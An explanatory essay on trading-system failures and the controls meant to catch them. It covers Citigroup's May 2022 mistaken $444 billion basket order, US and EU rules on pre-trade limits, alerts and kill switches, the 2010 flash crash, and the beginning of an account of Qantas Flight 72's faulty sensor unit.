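Britain had a bank holiday on 2 May. Citigroup had received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trade would leave the firm exposed to a fall in those shares, so a trader on its Delta One desk set out to sell some of them as a hedge, beginning with $58 million of European stocks. The spreadsheet tool for breaking the index down into individual stocks was not working, so at 08:54 the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order management system, using a pre-loaded index of European shares.

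PTE let traders set the size of a basket in either of two fields, one for its value in dollars and one for its quantity in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. A unit cost about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion, with orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader checked the size but looked only at a field that was wrong that morning. It normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price at the previous day's close. The data feed for that price was down, and PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader expected 58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

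This fault did more damage than a blank field would have, because multiplying by −1 gives back whatever the trader typed. The check would therefore have appeared to confirm any mistake in that field.

Of the three gaps described earlier, the error lay in the one between intention and instruction. The algorithm carried out the order it was given, and the FCA found that it performed as the firm expected. The order comparison that would have stopped Knight's router would therefore have found nothing wrong here. Only a plausibility limit or a question to the trader could have revealed the mistake before the sales began.

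### The checks before the order left

PTE's hard blocks stopped any single-stock order over $2 billion or 200 million shares. Its soft blocks, which a trader could override, had much tighter limits of $50 million for a single stock, 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket.

At 08:56 PTE showed all the breaches in one pop-up with 711 lines, of which only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the lines concerned hard blocks and the rest soft ones. The pop-up had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader could press either without scrolling, and pressed the first.

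The most relevant warning, about the value of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list. It did not give the value because PTE lacked the market data to calculate it. This was the second check on the basket's value that missing data had weakened.

A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion. The figure was correct and was about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK", and neither regulator explains how the trader missed the figure.

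By then the hard blocks had removed 58 orders worth $248 billion, more than half of the basket's value. But the limit of $2 billion per order was far too high, and an order of average size for the basket, $1.27 billion, passed. The mistake had multiplied every order by about 7,700, so the limit stopped a stock only if the trader had intended to sell more than about $260,000 of it.

The hard blocks also checked each order separately. They cancelled some of the largest orders and released the rest, leaving a basket that no longer had even the proportions of a proper hedge. The average intended order was only about $166,000. When dozens of orders in one basket exceed $2 billion, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the whole basket. PTE could have had a rule that cancelled all the orders after a few such breaches.

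The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven more because of missing data and holiday market closures. The table shows what each layer removed.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion | 291 | $196 billion |
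| Rejected on entry to CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The final value is about $1.4 billion lower than subtraction gives, which matches the amount the firm had sold before the cancellation.

### Alerts on the screens of two teams

CitiSmart began processing the orders at 08:56:40. In the next six seconds it generated 284 information alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The alerts did not stop or delay any orders. They were meant for the Algorithmic Service Desk, which monitored orders from the firm's own traders.

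Nobody was at that desk. It was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year, and at 08:48 it had handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk because of planned leave. The handover went as arranged, but the Electronic Execution desk normally looked after outside clients' orders and did not usually monitor suspensions of internal orders, so the alerts reached someone who did not routinely handle them.

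The monitoring screen showed that the 284 alerts all came from one desk and one trader. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that if the covering desk had passed the alerts on, someone could have told the trader, who could have cancelled the orders at once. The size of the orders gave the person watching the screen enough reason to ask about them, even without knowing what the trader had intended.

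Prices then began to fall. Within five minutes of the first sales, the MSCI index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Clients asked the Electronic Execution desk about the drop, and the desk called trading desks within Citigroup and searched the newswires for a cause. The FCA says these enquiries happened while the market was dropping and the orders were still executing, but gives no exact times.

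While the desk was looking for the source of the fall, it was responsible for a screen that showed that source. It did not at first connect the fall with a Citigroup order, and did not report that CitiSmart was suspending large numbers of orders. It learned of the firm's role from a senior manager, only after the cancellation.

A second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, independently monitored for signs of disorderly markets. Its separate software, HALO, received some of the trading systems' alerts, and HALO's filters hid all but eight of the relevant ones. The team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It received no reply and followed up four hours later. Even without the filters, an e-mail to a desk busy with worried clients would have been an unreliable way to stop a trade.

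The regulators' notices are inconsistent about what the filters hid. In some passages, both notices describe the hidden messages as information alerts, which reported large orders. In others, both describe them as alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended for exceeding a limit on the rate of messages, and the Prudential Regulation Authority says that 226 of 234 were hidden. The suspension alerts are more likely, because both notices give the figure of 226, and hiding all but eight of the 284 information alerts would have meant hiding 276. Either way, the team saw eight alerts and missed most of the value at risk.

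### The trader's discovery

At 09:07 the trader opened the firm's risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion, but the system showed a short position of $800 million, concentrated in European stocks and growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

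The warnings had failed, but the risk system exposed the error because it allowed a form of reconciliation. It recorded the firm's actual position independently of the figures in PTE, and the trader knew what that position should be. Someone from another team might have seen nothing odd in the same $800 million. But the timing was lucky, since the trader had no reason to suspect the basket and could have opened the system much later.

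Detection took a little over ten minutes from the start of trading, and deciding and stopping took about three and a half more. The firm sold roughly $100 million of shares a minute on average, so it may have sold some $350 million in those last minutes. Neither regulator explains why the trader needed several attempts to cancel. A stop command that worked the first time would have prevented some of those sales at little cost.

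### How slicing kept the window open

The trader had chosen an algorithm that aims for the *volume-weighted average price*, the average price of a stock over a period with each trade weighted by its size. The algorithm divides a large order into small pieces and sells them through the day, selling more at times when the stock usually trades more. Traders use it to avoid pushing the price down. Here it also limited how much the firm could sell before somebody noticed the mistake.

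By the time of the cancellation, the algorithm had started executing 283 of the 284 orders, but it had sold only $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it had received, or 0.7%. An algorithm that sent each order to the market in full would have left almost no time to cancel.

Slicing explains only part of that low figure. If most of the exchanges were due to close at about 16:30 London time, 14 minutes was about 3% of the remaining trading day, so selling at an even pace would have reached nearly $6 billion. Part of the difference may come from the usual pattern of trading during the day, and part must come from the 242 orders that CitiSmart suspended.

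Four controls in CitiSmart produced those suspensions. One stopped an order if messages about it went out too fast, and the count of 234 suspension alerts suggests that it caused most of them. Such a control can act within seconds without any information about the trader's intent, because it measures only the order's behaviour. But the Algorithmic Service Desk had the authority to release suspended orders back to the market, so a person who took the suspensions for false alarms could have restarted the sales.

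Slicing the order left more time to limit some harms than others. At 09:10 Citigroup could still avoid most of its own potential losses. The firm lost $48 million, or 3.4 cents for each dollar of shares sold, on less than a hundredth of the order. For other investors it was too late within the first five minutes, when the index fell. The regulators state only that the fall coincided with the sales, but they treat the incident as one that might have created or contributed to a disorderly market. Slicing spreads an order over time, but when an order is thousands of times too large, its slices are also far too large. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds that markets are typically thin on public holidays, when fewer buyers are present to absorb such sales.

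### Limits that were absent, loose or out of date

The simplest missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had operated under one since May 2013, and its limit in May 2022 was $4 billion. The firm had never added the block to the version of PTE that the London desk used. The FCA found that such a block would have prevented the incident.

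In London, a hard block stopped any order for more than 95% of a stock's average daily volume if the trader sent it directly to an exchange. The block did not cover orders sent through CitiSmart's algorithms, including this basket, although they reached the same exchanges. According to the FCA, this block too would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. The Electronic Execution desk had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the start of the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. The increase was reasonable because a 5% threshold would have halted many sound orders. But nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The index was down by more than 4%,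 so many stocks had probably fallen between 5% and 15%. Both regulators found that the old threshold would have reduced the sales, and the Prudential Regulation Authority thought it would have done so significantly. A change made for a temporary reason is safer with an expiry date, after which the old value returns unless someone justifies keeping the new one.

The firm tested these controls one system at a time. It did not test what would happen downstream if a trader overrode a soft block by mistake, as happened with this order.

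Citigroup had also learned a year earlier that a control can be switched off without anyone noticing. In January 2021, its engineers switched off a check in the firm's order router because CitiSmart already performed the same check. A software bug switched off several others too, including one against duplicate orders. In May 2021, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The firm's monitoring staff received no alarm because the alarm depended on a control that the bug had disabled. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the router had sent more than a million. At 600 a second, a million orders take about half an hour, so the exchange probably took about 12 minutes to notice them and Citigroup up to 18 more to stop them.

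The firm repaired the limits within eleven days of the incident. It added a $4 billion hard block for baskets, lowered the single-stock limit from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the volume limit to orders bound for CitiSmart and returned the price control to 5%. These changes would easily have stopped this basket. The basket limit alone would still allow a basket 60 times the intended $58 million, or about $3.5 billion. The volume and single-stock limits might catch some of its orders, but the warning designed for a basket of that size is still the $100 million soft block, which works only if the trader reads and believes it.

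### Why people override warnings

Citigroup had evidence that its traders did not always take such warnings seriously. In November 2020, a Delta One trader closed a PTE pop-up about price limits on a $12.5 million basket. The warning was accurate, because a faulty software update had applied the limits to orders that should not have had them. The trader explained that problems with market data and price limits often triggered that pop-up. That year, internal auditors reported that managers in the firm's cash equities business did not monitor overrides of soft blocks in PTE and another system. Without that monitoring, the firm could not tell whether traders were overriding a few doubtful warnings or nearly all of them.

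Hospitals have measured the problem more thoroughly, because prescribing software records each warning and the doctor's response. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the software gave these clinicians 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. They became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per patient visit, and a further 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

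In the study, clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline as clinicians grew used to them. The number of warnings shown at once and their repetition mattered more than the common explanations, workload and familiarity. The study compared clinicians with one another without changing their software, so it shows an association but cannot prove the cause.

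Overriding a warning is often the right decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of prescribing alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate may therefore mean careless users or poor warnings, and someone has to examine a sample of overrides to tell which.

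Making the warnings more accurate may not be enough to restore trust in them. In a driving experiment described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds once these included false alarms, even when the sounds were usually reliable. Earlier studies found that people follow more reliable warnings more often, so the question is not settled.

These findings come from clinics and driving experiments, so they apply to a trading desk only by analogy, but they suggest that a single warning would have been more effective than 711 in one box. Nearly all of the warnings followed from a single mistake, so they were highly repetitive, though they were not false alarms. A one-line message that the basket was thousands of times the desk's usual size would have given the trader the same information. Neither regulator reports how many lines a normal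 basket produced, so it is unclear whether the length of the list should itself have alarmed the trader.

A firm would want filters like those in HALO because of the same pressure to reduce the number of alerts, but a filter can hide important alerts along with trivial ones. Ranking alerts by the value at stake reduces the burden without hiding anything, and Citigroup had identified the need for it after an incident in May 2018. The Electronic Execution desk was working through rejected orders in sequence rather than by size. It resubmitted part of a large purchase but did not see the alert for the matching sale until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup's internal review called for a ranking by value in the monitoring tool that displayed the 284 alerts in 2022.

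## How trading firms and exchanges are required to detect and stop errors

Knight Capital and Citigroup were both subject to rules meant to prevent errors like theirs. The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, under which the SEC fined Knight. The SEC adopted it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their access. In the European Union, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, covers firms that trade using algorithms. It is a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets.

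Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. In the British text, the article on firms' annual self-assessment changed in October 2025, but the articles on order limits, monitoring, reconciliation and cancellation have not changed since 1 January 2021.

Rule 15c3-5 requires "reasonably designed" controls and leaves most of the design to the broker, while RTS 6 lists particular controls. The table lists the requirements of both rules in the order they would apply to an error.

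| Stage | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Limits on credit or capital, price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume, messages and repeated executions |
| During trading | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff | Monitoring by the trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| After the trade | No explicit duty to reconcile | Comparison with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearers |
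| Emergency | No explicit duty to have a kill switch | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

### Limits before an order leaves

The American rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders outside its price or size limits, "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time". Checking over a short period matters because a limit on single orders would miss a rapid series of small ones, such as Knight's trades of about 100 shares each.

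Article 15 of RTS 6 requires four limits for every financial instrument. *Price collars* block orders outside a set price range. The other three cap the value of an order, its volume, and the number of messages the firm sends to submit, change or cancel orders. A further control, the *repeated automated execution throttle*, counts how often an algorithm has applied the same strategy. The trading system switches off when the count reaches a preset number, without anyone first judging whether the repetition is a mistake, and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

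These limits work better if a firm counts orders as soon as it sends them. Suppose a firm allows itself $10 million of purchases and an algorithm generates 100 orders of $200,000 each within a second, before any of them trades. If the firm counts only completed trades, its total is still zero and all 100 orders, worth $20 million, go out. If it counts each order when it sends it, the control blocks the fifty-first. RTS 6 requires firms to include orders in the calculation immediately after sending them. Some of Knight's position limits left out orders that had not yet traded.

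Neither text prescribes a figure for any of these limits, so a firm can have every control on the list and still set them too loosely to help, as Citigroup did with its hard block of $2 billion per order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has since issued more detailed but non-binding guidance. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA asks firms to base their limits on quantitative data, document the reasons, and test the limits before use and after any event that suggests they have failed.

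RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. ESMA adds that traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit. They also should not be able to avoid the block by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that the trader have to do something active, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, and retyping the quantity would have given the trader another chance to notice the wrong field.

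The guidance also covers the fault in Knight's router. ESMA expects firms to apply limits to both the parent order and its child orders, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent, because of "possible loops of the executing algorithm". After Knight's losses, the SEC described a similar check that compares the orders leaving a system with those entering it. The EU definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only choose the venue for an order, but includes those that split orders automatically, as Knight's router did.

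Some firms now use artificial intelligence to produce signals that conventional trading algorithms act on, often without human intervention. ESMA asks these firms to consider the risks of those signals when they set their limits. It also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested.

### Alerts during trading

Limits catch only the errors their designers anticipated, so RTS 6 also requires real-time monitoring whenever a firm is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must monitor it. ESMA does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it considers an IT department to lack the authority and tools to challenge a trader.

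Article 16 sets the only limit in seconds: "Real-time alerts shall be generated within five seconds after the relevant event." Knight's failure added about $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds on average. At a loss of 7 cents on the dollar, five seconds of trading would have lost somewhat under $1 million, a small part of the final $460 million. An alert that fast would have been early enough to prevent most of Knight's loss if someone had acted on it.

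The five seconds run from the event that triggers the alert, such as a position passing a threshold, but a slow divergence may take much longer than that to reach the threshold. Staff then have to respond "in a timely manner", and the firm has to take remedial action as soon as possible, but neither has a fixed deadline. In a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the regulation), the European Commission qualifies the duty further by referring to a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. Citigroup's alerts appeared within seconds, but the sales went on for almost 14 minutes.

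RTS 6 addresses one cause of slow decisions by requiring firms to test their communication channels regularly, so that monitoring staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency. Exchanges and regulators must also be able to reach those staff at all times.

The surveillance system for market manipulation, by contrast, may produce its alerts on the next trading day. The difference is reasonable because an investigation of manipulation can still succeed days later, while an erroneous order does most of its damage within minutes.

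Rule 15c3-5 requires that surveillance staff receive "immediate post-trade execution reports". During Knight's failure, these would have arrived at about 1,500 a second, too many for anyone to read. In an article on alerting, DeCoster, an executive at the trading software company FIXFlyer, distinguishes monitoring, which supplies information to people who look for it, from an alert, which interrupts someone because action is needed. Under his distinction, ten thousand rejected orders within a minute should produce one critical alert. He also wants alerts to come from outside the trading application, for example from the gateway through which orders leave, because a faulty application may not detect its own errors. He gives no data and his company sells software for this work, but his advice applies to both Knight's unread e-mails and Citigroup's 711-line pop-up.

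### Comparing records after each trade

Article 17 of RTS 6 requires a firm to reconcile its own trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers, clearing firms (which settle trades and guarantee payment) and data providers. The firm must do this in real time if those parties supply the information in real time. It must also be able to calculate its own exposure and that of its traders and clients at any moment.

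Suppose a firm's log shows purchases of 1,000 shares and the exchange's record shows 1,300. The firm may have missed a message, or its software may have sent an order without logging it. Either way, the firm's calculation of its position is wrong, and so are any limits that depend on it. The firm can find the error only by checking its log against the exchange's record.

This kind of reconciliation compares two records of what the firm did, so it has a narrower purpose than comparing the firm's actions with its instructions. If a router buys 1.9 million shares for a customer who ordered a few hundred and logs every purchase correctly, its log will match the exchange's record. To find the error, the firm also has to compare the purchases with the customer's order. In EU practice, that comparison comes from ESMA's non-binding expectation about parent and child orders rather than from the binding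 article on reconciliation.

### Cancelling the orders that remain

If the earlier controls fail, the firm needs a kill switch. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires that, in an emergency, the firm be able to immediately withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" from every venue to which it is connected. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

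Firms asked whether the article meant one button that cancels every order in every market. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to combine procedures with technical switches, in a form that suits their systems, but requires that a single decision be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them immediately. A firm with six separate systems can therefore keep six switches, provided that using them together takes only one decision.

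Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. If Knight had cancelled all its open orders at 10:00, it would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, and it would have had to disconnect the router to stop it from sending more orders. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will shut down an algorithm and manage the remaining orders and positions, and to test those plans once a year. A trading firm reaches a safe state only when it has also closed or hedged its positions, which may take days.

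A companion EU regulation, Delegated Regulation 2017/584 (RTS 7), requires a trading venue, such as an exchange, to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations, none of which depends on an amount of money: when the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and when the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

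The New York Stock Exchange's Rule 7.19 lets a member, or the clearing firm that stands behind its trades, set an optional daily limit on the combined value of the member's purchases and sales, including open orders. If the member exceeds the limit, the exchange can send a notice, block new orders, or block new orders and cancel the open ones, depending on what the member or clearing firm has chosen. Either can also order a cancellation directly.

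Such a threshold should add purchases and sales together. Knight ended with $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short, so a limit that subtracted one from the other would have counted only $350 million. But each exchange counts only the orders it receives, so a firm that spreads its orders over a dozen exchanges can stay below the limit at each. The exchange's switch, like the firm's own, also leaves completed trades in place.

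Any switch that works by sending cancellations depends on the exchange to process them. On 8 December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share of J-Com, a staffing company first listed that day, for ¥610,000. Instead, the trader entered an order to sell 610,000 shares for ¥1 each, about 42 times as many shares as the company had issued, and dismissed a warning. Mizuho soon noticed the mistake and repeatedly tried to cancel the order, but a defect in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's system blocked its attempts. Mizuho had to buy shares back and lost about ¥40 billion.

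The mistaken order had the same stated value as the intended one, ¥610,000, so a limit on order value would have let it through. A volume limit or a price collar would have stopped it, which is a good reason for RTS 6 to require all three. Once the order was in the exchange's system, disconnecting Mizuho's computers would not have removed it. Only the exchange could then stop the sales, by suspending trading in J-Com. In 2009 the Tokyo District Court faulted the exchange for not doing this and ordered it to pay Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion.

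### A detector that compares a firm with the market

A kill switch also needs a trigger. In the Morgan Stanley patent *Trading anomaly kill switch*, Damodaran, Huddleston and Pendergast (2019) describe a system that detects abnormal trading and stops it without human intervention. They cite Knight's losses as an example of the problem.

The detector works from copies of the firm's order messages. Network taps on both sides of a component, such as an order router, make the copies without delaying the orders. It also receives reports of trades directly from the exchanges. It then carries out the following steps for each stock:

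1. It works out the firm's usual share of the market. In the patent's example, a stock trades 18.5 million shares a day and the firm accounts for 10.8% of them, or about 2 million.
2. It sets a moving window in shares traded, for example 100,000, instead of minutes. The window covers a shorter time when trading is busy, so the detector responds faster then.
3. Within the window, it calculates one moving average for the firm's order flow and another for the market's trades, allowing for cancelled, replaced, rejected and sliced orders.
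4. It checks whether the two averages move together. If they normally rise and fall together, their covariance is positive. A change to negative marks a possible anomaly.
5. It measures how large the deviation is and how long it lasts, using a second type of moving average. A brief deviation that returns to normal need not trigger a halt.

The moving averages in step 3 are exponentially weighted, which in the usual form means

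$$A_k = \alpha x_k + (1-\alpha)A_{k-1}$$

where $x_k$ is the latest volume, $A_k$ is the new average and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to recent trading, so the average reacts sooner but also follows harmless fluctuations more closely. Step 5 involves the same trade between delay and false alarms, since waiting to see whether a deviation persists gives a real fault more time.

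A separate check compares what enters a component with what leaves it. For example, orders to sell 2,000 shares at $14.00 and 1,000 at $14.10 enter a router, which splits them among five exchanges. The orders that leave must add up to 3,000 shares and $42,100. If the router puts 100 of the $14.10 shares into an order at $14.00, the share count still matches but the total value is $10 too low, and the detector attributes the error to that router.

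When the detector finds an anomaly, it starts with the least disruptive response, ordering the software process to stop trading the affected stock. If that fails, it ends the process, then shuts down the server, then the network connections to the exchanges, and finally the power to the equipment. Each level works even if the faulty part ignores the previous level's commands. But each failed attempt takes time, so the system described in the patent can skip levels when it finds large deviations in several stocks.

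The patent describes its inventors' design but reports no test results, such as a detection delay or a false alarm rate. A patent office does not require a system to perform well in a real market before granting a patent.

The design's check of orders in against orders out would have caught Knight's router almost at once. Its comparison with the market might not have, because a firm's trades are part of the market's volume. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in some stocks, so its surge would have raised both averages together and could have kept the covariance positive. Citigroup's algorithm would have been even harder to detect. It sent out exactly the orders it had received, so the totals would have balanced, and it was designed to sell more when the market usually trades more.

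### Whether a person should pull the switch

David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, argues in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* for "computers monitoring computers" because he thinks people lack the capacity to monitor such complex systems. Knight's failure supports automated monitoring because the firm's unwanted positions passed their limit before a person could respond.

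The argument for having a person decide whether to halt trading is that false alarms can do harm. An unnecessary halt can leave a firm with unhedged positions and its customers without service. If many firms have similar detectors, unusual but legitimate trading could make them all withdraw at once, when other investors most need someone to trade with. A person may know about a news announcement or an unusually large client order that explains the alarm.

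A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of loss. Let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is real, $r$ the loss per minute while a real fault continues, $t$ the minutes a person needs to decide, and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary halt. If the person always decides correctly, an automatic halt is still better on average when

$$p\,r\,t > (1-p)\,C$$

At Knight's average loss of about $10 million a minute, taking five minutes to decide whether to halt costs $50 million. If an unnecessary halt costs $1 million, halting automatically is better whenever more than about 2% of alarms are real. If an unnecessary halt costs $50 million, at least half of the alarms would have to be real. Both halt costs are illustrative. Few firms will know the share of alarms that are real, $p$, precisely, but they can estimate the loss rate, $r$, and the decision time, $t$, from past incidents and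 drills.

The two approaches also work well together. The execution throttle in RTS 6 halts a strategy automatically and leaves the decision to restart it to a person. Damodaran and colleagues let mild deviations trigger only an alert, but severe ones can trigger a halt. Limiting an automatic halt to one algorithm or one stock lowers $C$, which makes it easier to justify acting without a person.

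### When the algorithm follows its instruction

None of these comparisons helps if the algorithm follows its owner's order but the order itself harms the market. The best-known example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, described it that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had traded in that minute, it would aim to sell 1,800, and if 100,000 had traded, it would aim to sell 9,000. According to the two regulators, high-speed traders bought some of the contracts, then passed them rapidly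 back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new long-term buyers, so the algorithm sold faster.

From 2:41 the price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The algorithm was following its instruction, so a check for departures from that instruction would have found nothing. The problem was the effect on the market, which the control that responded did measure. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, detected that further trades could set off a cascade of price falls and paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered, even though the algorithm kept selling.

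The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling afterwards, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their values shortly before. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

Several parties disputed the official account. The exchange's owner, CME Group, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-Mini volume, and that the investor sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm mostly waited for buyers to come to it and did not push the price down. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market that day by placing large sell orders he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The 2010 report did not mention him. All this weakens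 the claim that one algorithm caused the crash, but whatever the algorithm's share of the blame, checking it against its instruction would have found nothing wrong.

US regulators responded by extending pauses to individual shares. Under the system in force since 2013, exchanges may not trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The regulators also tightened the market-wide rules. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

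A pause gives people time to find out why a price has moved and gives buyers time to return, and it can begin before anyone has identified the order responsible. It is less effective when the uncertainty outlasts it. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three pauses each, so in many cases the first pause did not settle the price. The recovery in 2010 began right after the five-second pause, which is good evidence that the pause helped, but one event is not enough to establish that prices would otherwise have kept falling.

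### What regulators found in practice

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many placed them at an internal gateway that blocked any order breaching a limit. Most of the weaknesses were in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood poorly how they worked. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

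These weaknesses delay a decision after an alarm. A firm with good limits but no one clearly responsible for them may leave a limit unchanged for two years, as Citigroup did, or lose time in an emergency while staff work out who can act.

The review relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request, and meetings, so it is better evidence of what controls firms have than of how those controls would perform during a real fault. It also provides little evidence about large banks such as Citigroup. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had asked two firms for attestations, which are formal commitments to make improvements, and had made no further data requests since the review.

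ESMA's findings were less favourable. After the flash crash of May 2022, the month of Citigroup's mistaken sales, ESMA (2024) announced a joint review with national regulators and sent questionnaires to a sample of firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The review led to the February 2026 guidance on hard blocks, soft blocks and child orders.

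In the United States, brokers regulate themselves through FINRA, which the SEC supervises. Each year, FINRA (2025) publishes findings from its inspections and practices it considers effective. In its 2023 report, it criticised brokers for lacking procedures to ensure they reversed temporary changes to credit and capital thresholds, the same weakness that left Citigroup's price control at 15%.

The FCA and ESMA reviews examined whether firms have controls and how they manage them, but not whether the controls have reduced losses. That would be difficult to measure. Knight lost $460 million while Rule 15c3-5 was in force, so the existence of a rule is poor evidence of protection, and orders stopped by a hard block usually leave no public record. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each control is triggered. With those counts, the sizes of the blocked orders, and a sample check of how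 many were mistakes, a regulator could begin to estimate the losses avoided.

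## Qantas Flight 72, 7 October 2008: a faulty unit that was not isolated

A trading firm can halt a faulty system and deal with its positions afterwards, but an airliner at cruising altitude has to keep flying, so its designers rely on isolating the faulty part. On 7 October 2008, that isolation failed on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. Two minutes after a sensor unit began sending false readings, the flight control computers pushed the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, and they did so again less than three minutes later.

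When the aircraft first pitched down, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which spent three years on the investigation.

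### Three sensor units and five computers

The A330 is *fly-by-wire*, meaning that computers move its control surfaces by electrical signals. One measurement the computers use is the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, which is normally 2 to 3 degrees in cruise. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers respond to a high angle by lowering the nose with the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail.

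Three identical *air data inertial reference units* supply the measurements. Each has an air data part, which uses sensors on the outside of the aircraft, and an inertial part, which tracks the aircraft's position and attitude using instruments inside the unit. Each unit has its own angle of attack sensor and works independently of the other two.

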